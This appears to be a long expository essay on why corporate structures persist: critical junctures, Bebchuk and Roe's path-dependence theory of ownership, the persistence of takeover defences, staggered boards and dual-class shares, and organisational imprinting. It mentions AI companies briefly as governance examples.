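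In 1963 and 1964 the court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides national law. These rulings score much lower on the two measures, because national courts and governments took until 1979 to accept them fully, and the court had the motive and enough cases to make the same rulings later. A researcher in 1957 could have seen that the negotiators might easily have left Article 177 out, but probably not that it would matter so much.

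Recent events are even harder to judge. Collier and Munck report that Roberts recast his argument about Latin America's market reforms of the 1990s several times, because the reforms' different effects on party systems became visible only in the following decade. Taylor Boas concludes that researchers may be unable to show that a recent change has an enduring legacy, though early evidence can rule out some reasons for denying that it was a critical juncture. For example, Roberts could show that party alignments had shifted neither gradually nor in the same way in every country. Similarly, we can ask what alternatives OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025 closed off, but it is too early to measure how long its terms last.

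### A checklist for companies

The checklist starts with a specific outcome, such as who elects most of the directors ten years later. Four questions then help decide whether a moment was critical to that outcome.

- Which options were open? Rejected drafts and competing offers are good evidence. If only one option was feasible, the decisive choice came earlier or there never was one.
- Who could choose? This means the people whose votes or consent the decision needed, who may not be the people in the news.
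- What closed the window? A share sale or an agreement with a regulator can make reversal much harder. If nothing did, the same people could have changed their minds a month later.
- Which mechanism carried the result forward? It might be a veto, or other arrangements that came to depend on the choice. It might also be what Mahoney calls a reactive sequence, a chain of events in which each one causes the next. Capoccia cites research on countries whose formal rules are unstable or unenforced, where people don't invest in the rules and replacing them stays cheap. A company policy that managers rewrite every year is weak for the same reason.

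The robotics company's two founders launched it with a public pledge that investors would never control it. Two years later, during the 30-day negotiation, a lawyer added the clause about the charity to a late draft. In year six, one of the company's machines injured several people, the chief executive resigned, and legislators held hearings. The outcome of interest is whether the charity still elects most of the directors ten years after the negotiation.

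| Question | Founding | Funding round | Crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which options were open? | Almost any charter | A draft with the clause and one without | No one proposed changing the charity's powers |
| Who could choose? | The two founders | The founders and the lead investor | The board, but only over the next chief executive |
| What closed the window? | Nothing; the founders owned every share and could rewrite the charter | Issuing the charity's special share | No window opened |
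| Which mechanism carried the result forward? | Only the founders' own wishes | The charity's veto over changes to its powers | The same veto, already in place |
| Critical for this outcome? | No | Yes | No |

The crisis was by far the most dramatic of the three events, but it does not count as a decisive moment. The clause does, although it would not have made the news.

Different facts, or a different question, could change these answers. The crisis would pass the test if investors had used it to demand the charity's removal and the charity had almost agreed, even though nothing would have changed. It might also pass on the actual facts if the question were who runs the company. The founding would pass if the founders had given the charity its special share on the first day, because from then on they could not have taken back its powers without the charity's consent.

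## Why countries kept different patterns of corporate ownership

A charity with a veto could still agree to give it up if somebody offered it enough. But people who control companies often refuse such offers, even when the change would make the company more valuable. Legal scholars explained these refusals while trying to understand why countries kept different patterns of corporate ownership.

In the 1990s, most large listed companies in the United States and Britain had dispersed ownership, with many small shareholders, no controlling one, and professional managers in charge. In most other rich countries, a listed company usually had a controlling shareholder, often a family. In one sample of 171 German companies, 85% had a single owner with at least a quarter of the votes. Yet living standards and business practices in these countries had become much more alike since the Second World War.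 Their companies also competed for the same customers and investors, so if one pattern was better, it should have spread.

Bebchuk and Roe (1999), in *A Theory of Path Dependence in Corporate Ownership and Governance*, argue that a country's pattern of corporate ownership depends partly on its earlier pattern. Suppose two countries have identical economies today, but companies in one started out with controlling shareholders and companies in the other did not. The difference can last because earlier ownership directly affects later ownership (structure-driven path dependence). It can also last because owners influence the laws that affect who owns companies later (rule-driven path dependence).

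### When keeping the old pattern makes sense

The best structure for a company can depend on how that company, or the companies around it, started out. Bebchuk and Roe give five reasons.

- Sunk adaptive costs. A company with dispersed shareholders may have designed its managers' pay, recruited independent directors and arranged its debts to keep managers in check. Much of that work would be useless under a controlling owner.
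- Complementarities. Two arrangements are complementary when each works better in the presence of the other. Dispersed ownership works better with transparent accounts and an active takeover market, and people build those only where many companies need them.
- Network effects. A structure is cheaper to use when investors and lawyers already know it from other companies.
- Endowment effects. People often value what they have more than they would pay to get it, so a family may want more for giving up control than it would have paid to acquire it. Bebchuk and Roe offer this one as speculation.
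- Multiple optima. If two structures are about equally good, the cost of switching is enough reason to stay.

German law gives workers half the seats on the supervisory boards of large companies, a system called codetermination. Bebchuk and Roe think that managers and shareholders probably responded by keeping those boards weak and settling important matters in informal meetings between managers and the largest shareholders. Once this arrangement worked, neither group had much reason to change who owned the company.

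A country could keep its old ownership pattern forever for these five reasons without making anyone worse off. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this harmless kind of path dependence.

### A controller who refuses a better company

Old structures can also last when they are inefficient. Whoever controls a company can receive gains that its other owners don't, such as contracts for the controller's other businesses or the enjoyment of being in charge. Economists call these gains private benefits of control, a kind of rent, and the second half of Bebchuk and Roe's structure-driven theory is about people protecting them.

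The following numbers are illustrative and follow the structure of the example in their paper. A company has a million shares, which together are worth $90 million to their owners. One shareholder owns 30% of the shares and controls the company, from which she takes another $20 million in private benefits. If she sold her shares to the public and ownership became dispersed, the private benefits would end and the million shares would be worth $115 million.

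| | Controller | Other shareholders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a controller | $47m ($27m in shares, $20m in private benefits) | $63m | $110m |
| With dispersed ownership | $34.5m | $80.5m | $115m |
| Change | −$12.5m | +$17.5m | +$5m |

The change would create $5 million, but the controller refuses it because she would lose $12.5 million. Selling the whole business for $115 million doesn't help her either, since her 30% share would still be $34.5 million.

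If the controlling owner still held every share and were only now taking the company public, she would sell all of them to dispersed investors. That would bring her $115 million. Selling 70% and keeping control would bring her $63 million in cash and leave her with $47 million in value, a total of $110 million. But she sold the 70% years ago, perhaps when a controlling owner was better for the company, and she can't charge those buyers more now. So two companies in identical circumstances today can have different patterns of ownership because one of them listed earlier.

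In general, the controller refuses when

kW < k(V − B) + B

which rearranges to

W < V + B(1 − k)/k

where k is her fraction of the shares, V is the company's total value now, including her private benefits, B is the private benefits and W is the value under dispersed ownership. In Bebchuk and Roe's own example, the controller owns half of a company worth $100 and gets $60 of that value, so her private benefits are $20. She refuses unless dispersed ownership would make the company worth more than $120, and the formula agrees. (A footnote in their paper has the fraction upside down, which makes no difference there because the controller owns exactly half.)

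In the illustration, dispersed ownership would have to make the company worth about $156.7 million before the controller agreed, an improvement of more than 40%. The result depends heavily on how much she owns:

| Controller's stake | What she has now | Value at which she would agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $29m | $290m |
| 30% | $47m | $156.7m |
| 50% | $65m | $130m |
| 70% | $83m | $118.6m |

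A controller with a small stake bears little of the cost of a bad ownership structure but keeps all the private benefits of control, so she will tolerate a much worse structure than a controller with a large stake would.

Bebchuk and Roe allow that a controller will give up such a structure if the improvement is large enough, or if a law abolishes private benefits. If the $20 million went to all the shareholders instead, her shares would be worth $33 million, so she would accept $34.5 million.

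### Why the other shareholders do not pay her

The other shareholders would gain $17.5 million and the controller would lose $12.5 million, so they could pay her $15 million to agree and everyone would be better off. If people could make every such bargain at no cost, as in the ideal case that economists associate with Ronald Coase, bad structures would never last.

Suppose the other shares belong to 7,000 people with 100 shares each. Each would gain $2,500 from the change and would have to contribute about $2,143 towards the payment. But one person's contribution hardly affects whether the group raises enough, and someone who pays nothing still gets the $2,500 if the others pay. Everyone therefore has a reason not to contribute, and the group doesn't raise the money.

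The controller could instead try to buy out the other shareholders. Their shares are worth $90 each today, and she would profit at any price up to about $97, because she could then sell the whole company to dispersed investors for $115 million. But a shareholder who expects her to succeed won't sell at $97, since each share will be worth $115 once she has finished. If they all wait for $115, she pays $80.5 million for their shares and keeps $34.5 million from the sale, the same amount she had already turned down.

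Managers can also block a change from dispersed to concentrated ownership. In another of Bebchuk and Roe's examples, a company with dispersed shareholders is worth $100, its managers get private benefits of $3, and a buyer who wants to become the controlling owner offers $110. Managers who own less than 30% of the shares gain less than $3 from the higher price, so they would rather keep their independence. They can block the sale because a merger needs their approval and they can fight a hostile bid.

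Bebchuk and Roe argue that competition won't necessarily force such companies to change. The values in their examples already include any damage from competition, and a company that loses 10% of its value to a poor structure may still sell good products at a profit. Many established companies pay for their investments out of earnings and rarely need new shareholders. One that does can raise the same sum by selling a few more shares.

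### How owners shape the laws

Even legislators who cared only about the public interest might keep old laws, because lawyers, accountants and courts have learned to work with them. But Bebchuk and Roe put more weight on lobbying. The people who control a country's companies have money, status and access to politicians, which they use to defend the laws that keep them in control.

In the United States, managers of companies with dispersed ownership campaigned for rules against hostile takeovers and for limits on how much stock banks and insurers could own and use. By 1906 life insurers could no longer be active owners of large blocks of shares. These rules make it harder for a controlling shareholder to emerge, which leaves more managers of dispersed companies to defend them. In countries where most companies have a controlling shareholder, these shareholders defend lax rules on the private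 benefits they can take from their companies, because the benefits make control worth keeping.

New company laws usually apply to old companies as well as new ones, which strengthens current controllers' resistance to strict rules. They might not care about a strict rule that bound only future controllers, but Bebchuk and Roe think exempting current controllers would be hard to defend in public and hard to enforce.

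A company in a country with poor laws can copy better ones into its charter, but it can't copy the courts and precedents that make them work. Moving to another country usually has tax and regulatory consequences that moving between American states does not. A central authority could impose one set of rules on everyone, but by 1996 the European Commission had been promoting a European company statute for 26 years without success. Bebchuk and Roe suggest that British managers, Italian families and German unions wanted very different laws but all opposed letting Brussels choose for them.

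### The case for convergence

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The End of History for Corporate Law*, thought one model of corporate governance had already won. They argued that business, government and legal elites in the major economies had come to agree that managers should serve shareholders, including small ones, and that contracts and regulation should protect everyone else. They attributed this agreement to the failure of the alternatives, competition between companies, and the growing number of people who owned shares through pension and mutual funds. They noted that in most European countries the stock market had grown three- or fourfold relative to the economy in twenty years.

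Hansmann and Kraakman expected shareholder-oriented companies to win among start-ups and in new industries, leaving other models to old companies and mature products. They did not expect such companies to drive their rivals out of established markets, where an inefficient company can survive by accepting low returns. Bebchuk and Roe answer that new companies had not yet removed the differences between countries. They suggest that controllers may outbid others for new businesses because a larger company brings its controller larger private benefits.

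Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Hansmann and Kraakman were writing about law and beliefs, and they said that their model suits companies with and without a controlling shareholder. They could be right about the law while Bebchuk and Roe are right about ownership. The protection of small shareholders connects the two theories, because better protection reduces a controller's private benefits and gives her less reason to block change. But the protection has to be very good. If a law cut her private benefits from $20 million to $3 million and passed the rest on to all the shareholders, she would have $35.1 million and would still refuse $34.5 million.

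Gilson (2001), in *Globalizing Corporate Governance*, distinguishes convergence of form from convergence of function. Companies in two countries may keep different legal structures and still come to behave alike. For example, American shareholders might remove a failing chief executive through a takeover, while a German bank does it by speaking privately to the supervisory board. Bebchuk and Roe cite 1994 research by Steven Kaplan that found similar tendencies in how board members lost their positions in Germany, Japan and the United States, but argue that a controlling shareholder still makes a large difference to how a company is run and for whom. Both points can be true, since two systems may remove bad managers equally quickly and still divide profits differently.

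The most direct challenge to the theory is historical. Coffee (2001), in *The Rise of Dispersed Ownership*, argued that dispersed ownership was already spreading in Europe without legal reform. He was also answering Rafael La Porta and three other economists, who had attributed dispersed ownership to the protection that common-law countries give small shareholders. Coffee found that dispersed ownership came before strong legal protection in both the United States and Britain. America's railways and steelmakers needed foreign capital, so companies voluntarily accepted constraints to reassure distant investors, and the New York Stock Exchange imposed its own rules. Once there were many small shareholders, they could lobby for laws to protect themselves.

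In Coffee's sequence, owners shape the law, which supports rule-driven path dependence. The sequence fits the other half of the theory less well, because private benefits of control were high in nineteenth-century America and ownership dispersed anyway. Owners who need outside money badly enough may give up control even where the law would let them profit from it, but often they don't need the money that badly. Coffee cites a study of Swedish companies going public, in which the controlling owner sold no shares in nearly 90% of the privately controlled cases and afterwards had 68.5% of the votes on average.

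### Why changing one part can fail

Bebchuk and Roe think persistence ends when a structure becomes costly enough. In *Path Dependence, Corporate Governance and Complementarity* (2000), Schmidt and Spindler doubt this because more pressure to improve can make a company less able to change. They compare a company to a short-sighted hiker who only walks uphill and gets stuck on the nearest hilltop, because she would have to go down first to reach a higher one.

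When the features of a company's governance suit one another, changing only one can make the company worse off, even if changing them all would make it better off. Take a company with four such features: a large shareholder, loans from a bank that knows it well, directors from inside the company, and accounts that give outsiders little information. Suppose it is worth 100 with these features and would be worth 120 if it replaced all four, but only 85 if it replaced one. Reformers persuade it to appoint outside directors, which most people consider better. Its value falls to 85. It can now change the other three features, which takes years, or bring back the old directors and return to 100 at once. A company that is fighting for survival will probably bring back the old directors.

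Gordon (2017), in *Convergence and Persistence in Corporate Law and Governance*, cites research by Carola Frydman and Eric Hilt, who found that outside capital became more expensive for American railways when they had to remove investment bankers from their boards in the early twentieth century. The bankers had apparently been monitoring managers on behalf of investors. Independent directors can replace them without loss only if courts and securities regulators are strong enough to do some of the monitoring.

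Schmidt and Spindler also warn against counting every increase in similarity as convergence. If pressure drives all the companies with less efficient governance systems out of business, the survivors will look alike although none of them has changed. They add that a good capital market could cover the losses a company makes while changing systems, and that countries might even converge on the worse system.

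Schmidt and Spindler object that suitably defined switching costs can explain almost anything. The same objection applies to complementarity unless researchers say in advance which features belong together. The railway case is useful because a single feature changed and the cost showed up in the price of capital.

### What happened to ownership

The evidence in the 1990s suggested that ownership patterns were persisting. German banks kept saying they would sell their shares in other companies. Yet according to Bebchuk and Roe, the number of stakes of 5% or more that financial institutions held in the hundred largest German companies rose from about forty in 1990 to over fifty in 1996. In Japan, banks and insurers had owned about the same share of the largest companies for three decades, despite a banking crisis.

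Ownership patterns began to change almost as soon as their paper appeared. In December 1999 the German government proposed abolishing a tax of up to 60% on companies' gains from selling shares. Hansmann and Kraakman expected many large holdings to break up as a result. They also reported that Japan's *keiretsu*, groups of companies and banks that own shares in one another, were starting to break up as banks merged and looked for higher returns. By 2017 Gordon treated the unwinding of cross-holdings in both countries as an established trend.

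The German tax makes it hard to say why the holdings lasted. A bank that had bought shares for 20 and could sell them for 100 would have paid up to 48 in tax, so it had a good reason not to sell even if it got no private benefits. The theory of blocking controllers may therefore explain less of the German pattern than it seemed to in 1999.

Cross-holdings could shrink without a country adopting the American pattern of ownership. Gordon found that many formal rules had converged, though countries applied them differently, and that "Substantial differences in ownership structure persist". Families, foundations and entrepreneurs still controlled many companies, and China's growth had made state-owned companies far more prominent. In the United States, institutional investors had come to hold much of the stock once dispersed among many shareholders. The European Union still had no fully harmonised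 company law after more than twenty years of trying. Gordon attributed this mainly to governments that wanted to slow economic and political integration, rather than to the merits of each country's own rules.

Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means claimed in 1932 that early American corporations had a few owners who attended meetings, and that dispersed ownership came later. Hilt (2014), in *History of American Corporate Governance*, checked this against tax records that listed the shareholders of New York companies. Of the companies traded on the New York Stock Exchange in 1826, 52% had no shareholder who owned 10% or more, and 75% had none who owned 20% or more. Among the larger half of these companies, the figures were 71% and 94%, similar to those for large American companies in recent times. Ownership was this dispersed when there were almost no laws to protect investors, which fits Coffee's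 sequence, although the dispersion began earlier than he supposed.

The same companies had a voting rule that did not last. Many early charters gave large shareholders fewer votes per share than small ones. Under the Bank of New York's charter of 1791, someone with four shares had four votes, and someone with twenty had only nine. Such rules became rarer over the nineteenth century, possibly because large shareholders got around them by putting shares in their relatives' names.

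### From a country to a single company

The blocking condition already concerns a single company, so it applies to AI companies without change. It matters most when those who control a company own little of it. A founder whose shares carry extra votes may control a company with 10% of its stock, and would then refuse changes that a founder with half the stock would accept. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an extreme case, because its special share has no economic rights and so gains nothing when the company's value rises. A higher share price alone can't persuade the trustees to give up control if they value it at all, though under the theory they have no reason to keep it if they don't.

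The argument about why nobody pays the controller depends on a company having thousands of shareholders who can't organise. A private company with ten large investors can negotiate with them all together, and each investor can see that the deal will fail if they don't contribute. Early bargains should therefore be easier to buy out before a company lists its shares than afterwards.

Sunk adaptive costs, endowment effects and multiple optima can all operate inside one company. Complementarity can too, but only among arrangements the company controls, which do not include the courts, the stock exchange or the takeover market. Rule-driven persistence applies least well to a single company, because it depends on a whole class of owners influencing the law over decades. One company can rarely change the law, although in the United States it can move to a state whose laws it prefers.

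A lasting national pattern does not show that individual companies keep their structures. Most of the companies in Hilt's records for 1826 were banks and insurers, and by 1910 the largest American businesses were railways. Dispersed ownership could remain common in America even as new companies replaced the ones that had it. For evidence about individual companies, Bebchuk and Roe cite a study of American airlines by Stacey Kole and Kenneth Lehn. Deregulation had made airlines harder to manage, which called for smaller boards, more incentive pay and more concentrated ownership. New airlines started with these features, but the established ones were still adapting after twenty years.

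## Whether charter terms set early in a company's life last

Charters show in more detail than the airline study how slowly companies adapt, because listed companies have to disclose changes to their charters. Researchers followed thousands of American companies after they listed on the stock market and found that most kept the takeover protections they had at listing. The main exception is the staggered board, which most of the largest companies have given up since the 1990s.

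### The two-key rule

Neither the board nor the shareholders of a Delaware company can change its charter alone, according to Open Casebook, a collection of online law textbooks. This rule applies only once the company has received payment for shares. Until then, under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the directors can amend the charter on their own, or the incorporators can if there are no directors yet.

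A charter amendment must be proposed by the board and approved by shareholders. Founders who are the only directors and the only shareholders control both steps. Once outside investors have bought in, someone who dislikes an amendment may be able to stop it. The board has more power than the shareholders, because it starts every amendment and can reserve the right to drop one even after shareholders have voted for it. Shareholders who want a change that the board opposes can pass a non-binding request or elect new directors.

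Founders can also add keys. If the charter requires 80% of all votes for a change, a shareholder with 21% can block it alone.

A class vote can also protect a charter term, but it covers less than founders might expect. In 2022 the board of Fox Corporation proposed a charter amendment to protect its officers from some claims for damages. The Delaware courts held that the amendment did not affect a special right of Fox's Class A shares, which normally carry no votes, so the holders of those shares got no separate vote. Founders who want a class vote to protect something should therefore write it into the charter as a power of that class.

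Requiring more parties to approve a charter amendment protects bad terms as well as good ones. Hansmann (2006) argues that this is why listed companies rarely depart from the standard terms in state law, although they are almost entirely free to do so. No amendment procedure reliably keeps a charter suitable over a company's long life, so companies rely on terms that the state can update for them.

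Delaware made one such update on 1 August 2026. Some charters let a majority of all the voting stock change the number of authorised shares. Listed companies can usually make this change by an easier vote that counts only the votes cast, but a lawyer could have argued that the charter clause ruled that out. Under the new text, the clause does not rule out the easier vote unless the charter expressly says so. An old clause can therefore lose some of its force without anyone amending the charter.

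### What a company gains from using the same terms as others

Michael Klausner, a scholar of corporate law, gave another reason for companies to keep to standard terms. He argued that the benefits of a legal regime rise as more companies use it, a claim that *Homogeneity Effects in Corporate Law* (2015) summarises and extends. When one company goes to court over a common clause, every other company with that clause learns what it means without paying for the lawsuit. Lawyers who have seen the clause many times can advise on it quickly, and investors know roughly how much it should affect the share price. *Stealth Governance* (2022) describes similar benefits from corporate law as a whole, whose shared rules make companies more predictable and easier to price.

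A company that adopts a popular clause also benefits from the rulings that other companies' lawsuits over that clause will produce in the next twenty years.

*Homogeneity Effects* adds that companies gain more from a charter term when its other users resemble them. A robotics company would learn more from a dispute at another robotics company than from one at a chain of bakeries, even if all three charters were identical.

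A company that is the only user of a term gets almost none of these network benefits, and investors who can't tell what the term will cost them may offer less for the shares. The network argument therefore explains why unusual terms are rare, and why new investors and their lawyers may press a company to drop one. It doesn't explain why an unusual term would last. If one does, the more likely reason is that someone with the power to block its removal wants to keep it.

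### What companies list with and what they keep

Buyers will pay more for shares in a company with an attractive charter, so owners who are about to list a company should leave out takeover defences if these reduce its value. Daines and Klausner (2001), in *Do IPO Charters Maximize Firm Value?*, found that such defences were common in charters at listing. They were no less common at companies backed by venture capitalists or buyout funds, whose managers are professional investors. Two theories of how the defences might make companies more efficient did not explain which companies had them.

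Companies have continued to go public with takeover defences. Schwartz (2015), in *Corporate Legacy*, found that essentially all modern companies did so, and that the vast majority had an effective staggered board.

*Bucking the Trend* considers whether managers adopt protections before listing because they still can. Suppose a manager owns 20% of a company, and a takeover defence would reduce the company's value by $10 million. She bears only $2 million of that loss, so she will want the defence if keeping her job is worth $3 million to her. This fits the blocking theory, but it is harder to explain why venture capitalists, who don't share her interest in keeping the job, agree to the defence.

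Johnson, Karpoff and Yi (2021), in *The Lifecycle Effects of Corporate Takeover Defenses*, tracked six takeover defences until 2014 at 2,283 companies that listed between 1997 and 2011, excluding those with unequal voting rights. The defences included staggered boards, supermajority requirements and poison pills, which dilute a hostile buyer's stake by letting other shareholders buy shares cheaply. Companies left these defences unchanged in 94.0% of the yearly observations, added one in 4.7% and removed one in only 1.3%.

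The average company had 2.40 of the six defences when it listed and 3.01 after ten years. Most of the increase came from poison pills and golden parachutes (large payments to managers who lose their jobs in a takeover). A board can usually adopt a poison pill without asking shareholders, but removing a charter clause requires approval from both the board and shareholders.

Of these companies, 93.3% removed no defences while researchers followed them. That figure overstates how permanent the defences are, because the researchers followed each company for only about seven years on average, as many were acquired and others left the stock market. If 1.3% of companies removed a defence each year, about 23% would have removed at least one after twenty years.

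The takeover defences lasted longer than their benefits. Johnson and colleagues estimate that each additional defence was associated with about $23.0 million more value at listing, but $41.5 million less at companies that had been listed for ten years. They think a young company's customers and partners are more willing to depend on it if a hostile buyer can't easily take it over. As the company matures, it needs this reassurance less, and the defences increasingly protect managers from shareholders.

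The pattern also appeared among the 544 companies that survived for at least ten years, which suggests that it didn't arise just because the mix of companies changed, for instance if buyers acquired the best-run ones. Some scholars object that most of the six defences hardly matter, because any board can adopt a poison pill when a bid arrives. These critics do take staggered boards seriously, and the results were similar when Johnson and colleagues counted only those.

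### The fall of the staggered board

On a staggered board, only some of the directors, typically a third, face election each year, so a hostile buyer with most of the votes may need two annual meetings to win a majority of the seats. In *Thirty Years of Change*, Guernsey, Guo and colleagues (2023) used machine learning and manual checks to identify which American listed companies had staggered boards between 1991 and 2020.

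| Companies | Staggered boards, early 1990s | Staggered boards, 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S&P 500 | 60% | 12% |
| S&P 1500, which includes the S&P 500 | 58% | 31% |
| Companies outside the S&P 1500 | 42% | 52% |

Staggered boards became rarer among the largest companies but more common among the rest. In the 1990s, companies rarely dropped them as they aged, but between 2011 and 2020, 73% of the youngest companies had one, compared with 33% of the oldest.

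The best-known campaign against staggered boards came from the Shareholder Rights Project at Harvard Law School, directed by Lucian Bebchuk, who had developed the blocking theory with Mark Roe. The project submitted proposals mainly on behalf of public pension funds. *Toward Board Declassification in 100 S&P 500 and Fortune 500 Companies* (Bebchuk, Hirst and Rhee, 2014) reports that 81 companies ended their staggered boards in 2012 and 2013. Shareholders passed 58 of the project's proposals, 95% of those that went to a vote, with average support of 81% of the votes cast. The project's opponents concede that it succeeded. The Lipton Archive's *The Classified Board Duels* (2017) counts proposals at 129 companies over three academic years, and 102 staggered boards removed.

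These proposals were non-binding, so the boards could legally have ignored them. But directors who reject a proposal that 81% of voters support must later ask the same shareholders to re-elect them. A staggered board delays that vote for some directors but doesn't prevent it.

The campaign can't explain most of the decline at large companies. Bebchuk and colleagues counted 126 S&P 500 companies, or about 25%, that still had staggered boards at the start of 2012. By then, the proportion had already fallen by about 35 percentage points, out of a total decline of 48 points by 2020.

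Guernsey and colleagues point to slower changes in share ownership. Index funds hold shares in every company in an index and can't sell the ones whose governance they dislike, so they have more reason to press for changes. Shareholders also paid more attention to governance after the corporate scandals of the early 2000s, and hedge funds increasingly targeted older companies. The researchers don't claim to have shown that any of these changes caused the decline, but their explanation fits the fact that in the 2010s companies, especially older ones, began dropping their staggered boards after joining the S&P 1500. The loss of value at older companies with staggered boards also disappeared in that decade.

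### Companies with unequal votes

Dual-class companies have shares with different numbers of votes. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2018; the later version covers 1980 to 2019) compared them with similar companies whose shares had equal votes. The dual-class companies were worth 14% more on average, relative to their assets, at the end of the year they listed. Seven to nine years after listing, they were worth less than the others.

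Only about 20% of the dual-class companies moved to equal votes within ten years of listing. Meanwhile, the gap between the insiders' share of the votes and their share of the stock tended to widen, and companies where it widened lost more value. But Cremers and colleagues acknowledge that strong companies may be better able to insist on unequal votes, and that their early advantage might have faded under any charter.

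In *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2019, rewritten August 2026), Kim, Levit and Michaely tried to separate these explanations by studying companies that switched between equal and unequal votes. They found about 1,150 companies that had unequal votes at some point between 1971 and 2022. About 230 of these had started with equal votes, so founder control isn't always a choice made at the start. About 350 had given up unequal votes.

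In the year a company adopted unequal votes, its value relative to its assets rose compared with companies that didn't switch. Most of this advantage remained after five years, but almost none was left after ten. The companies also produced more patents, and this effect did not fade. That is hard to explain if the only difference was that strong companies chose unequal votes. When companies aged twelve or younger announced the switch, their shares rose 2.9% more than expected. The reaction for older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, which made it slightly negative.

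### What separated the terms that fell from those that stayed

Staggered boards disappeared from large companies and spread among small ones. Shareholders' ability to organise is a more likely explanation than legal difficulty, since removing a similar clause generally takes the same consents at companies of either size. Johnson and colleagues found that companies were more likely to remove a defence when it was costly and when their shareholders could act together more easily.

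Staggered boards were much the same everywhere, which also helped the campaign against them. The Harvard project could send nearly the same proposal to more than a hundred companies, and investors who had considered the question once didn't need to start again. A standard term's popularity can therefore help its opponents too. Nobody could run such a campaign against Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, because no other company has it.

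Shareholders have much less power over a founder who holds most of the votes. Kim and colleagues report that shareholders made nearly three times as many proposals per year against unequal voting between 2021 and 2023 as in the previous decade. But such a founder can ignore all these proposals without risking the directors' seats.

Yet about 20% of dual-class companies gave up unequal votes within ten years. Companies in Johnson and colleagues' sample removed takeover defences at a rate of 1.3% a year, which would mean about 12% of them removing one over the same period. The comparison is rough because the samples differ. A founder who controls both the board and the shareholder vote can agree to a change without organising thousands of shareholders, which may explain the difference.

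Shareholder campaigns may become harder in some states. Alliance Advisors' *2025 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2025) reports that Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own a meaningful amount of stock before they can submit proposals. SpaceX, which owns xAI, is a Texas company.

### Whether unequal votes should expire

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued in 2017 that unequal voting rights should have a time limit, often called a sunset clause. They reasoned that a founder's vision may justify full control at first but matters less as the company matures. Founders also tend to sell stock over time, which makes private benefits of control more tempting. Because a founder has little reason to give up control, the charter should provide in advance for that control to end.

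As Cremers and colleagues describe the proposal, shareholders with no stake in the founder's control would vote a set number of years after listing on whether to keep the unequal voting rights. If they refused, all shares would carry the same number of votes. This would shift the burden of persuasion from shareholders who want to end the arrangement to the founder who wants to keep it. Cremers and colleagues suggest holding the vote after seven years, about when dual-class companies start to trade at a discount.

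Kim and colleagues reply that a time limit may weaken the founder's reasons to build the company in the first place. Once she has done the hard work, shareholders with equal votes could dismiss her and keep the results. If she can foresee this, she may put in less effort at the start. Unequal votes protect her from dismissal, but they also let her take more for herself as she becomes entrenched. In their model, the fraction of the company's cash flow that she takes after t years is

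b = φ(1 − e^(−τt))

where φ is the most she will ever take and τ is how quickly she becomes entrenched. Suppose φ is 20% and τ is 0.1, so she takes about 8% after five years and 17% after twenty. Suppose also that job security makes her work harder at the start, which raises cash flow by 10% in every later year. For every $100 that shareholders would get under equal votes, they get about $101 in year five and $91 in year twenty. They are better off for about six years and worse off after that.

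A time limit at year six looks ideal in this example, but only if the founder would work just as hard knowing about it. If she wouldn't, the limit could cost shareholders some of the 10% gain.

The evidence for this reply is only suggestive. Kim and colleagues found that companies with no time limit on unequal votes lost value at first when they moved to equal votes, while companies with a time limit showed no clear change. They suggest that founders with time limits had invested less in their companies, so there was less to lose. But investors can also anticipate a scheduled change and adjust the share price years earlier, which would leave little to observe when the change happens.

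The question affects more companies than it used to. Kim and colleagues report that over 40% of American listings in 2025 had unequal votes, and that dual-class companies made up over 9% of the stock market's value between 2013 and 2022, up from just over 2% in the early 1980s. Investors who want a time limit on unequal votes have their best chance before a company lists, while the founder still needs them to buy the shares.

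## Whether founding missions and ways of organising last

Founders also make choices that aren't written into a charter, such as whom to hire, how closely to supervise people and what the company is for. Changing these doesn't require a vote, so vetoes can't explain why they would last. Sociologists explain their persistence by imprinting, the lasting effect on an organisation of the conditions and ideas present at its founding.

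### The mark that a founding leaves

The term "imprinting" comes from biology, where a newly hatched gosling follows the first moving thing it sees and keeps following it. Arthur Stinchcombe brought the idea into sociology in 1965. He argued that founders build organisations with the resources and ideas of their day, so organisations of the same age resemble one another long afterwards. According to *Imprinting*, an entry in *The Palgrave Encyclopedia of Strategic Management*, considerable historical evidence fits this claim.

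Stinchcombe offered three reasons why an organisation's old features might survive. A feature may still be the best way to do the work, people may have a stake in it or have come to think it right, or the organisation may face too little competition to force a change. A feature that survives for the first reason isn't really a legacy of the founding, since a company starting today would choose it too.

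Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik reviewed the research in 2013 and defined imprinting more tightly. In their definition, an organisation takes on features of its surroundings during a short period when it is unusually open to influence, and keeps them after those surroundings have changed considerably. They allow for more than one such period, so a merger or a crisis might also imprint an organisation.

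Imprinting doesn't need increasing returns. Unlike the winner in Arthur's model, an imprinted feature can be at full strength on the first day and then persist, and the conditions at the start predict it. Suppose software companies founded when money was scarce hire cautiously, and those founded in a boom hire freely. If the two groups still differ ten years later, in the same market and with the same access to money, the conditions at their founding are probably part of the reason.

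The theory describes this pattern better than it explains it. *Mechanisms of Organizational Imprinting* (Becker, 2025) notes that knowledge of how imprinting occurs is still limited.

### The Stanford study of start-ups

In the mid-1990s, James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton began the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed nearly 200 Silicon Valley technology companies that were at most ten years old and had at least ten employees. The researchers asked founders how they had first pictured the company's relations with its staff: why people would stay, how to select them, and how to control their work. The answers could be combined in 36 ways, but most companies came close to one of five combinations.

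| Founder's model | Why people stay | How the company selects them | How it controls their work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers |
| Commitment | Attachment to the company | Fit with its culture | Peers |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal rules |
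| Autocracy | Pay | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

Founders' models usually lasted, though many companies had changed at least part of theirs by the time of the interviews. The models also affected later staffing, as companies whose founders had wanted a bureaucracy went on to employ more managers and administrators than those whose founders had relied on commitment.

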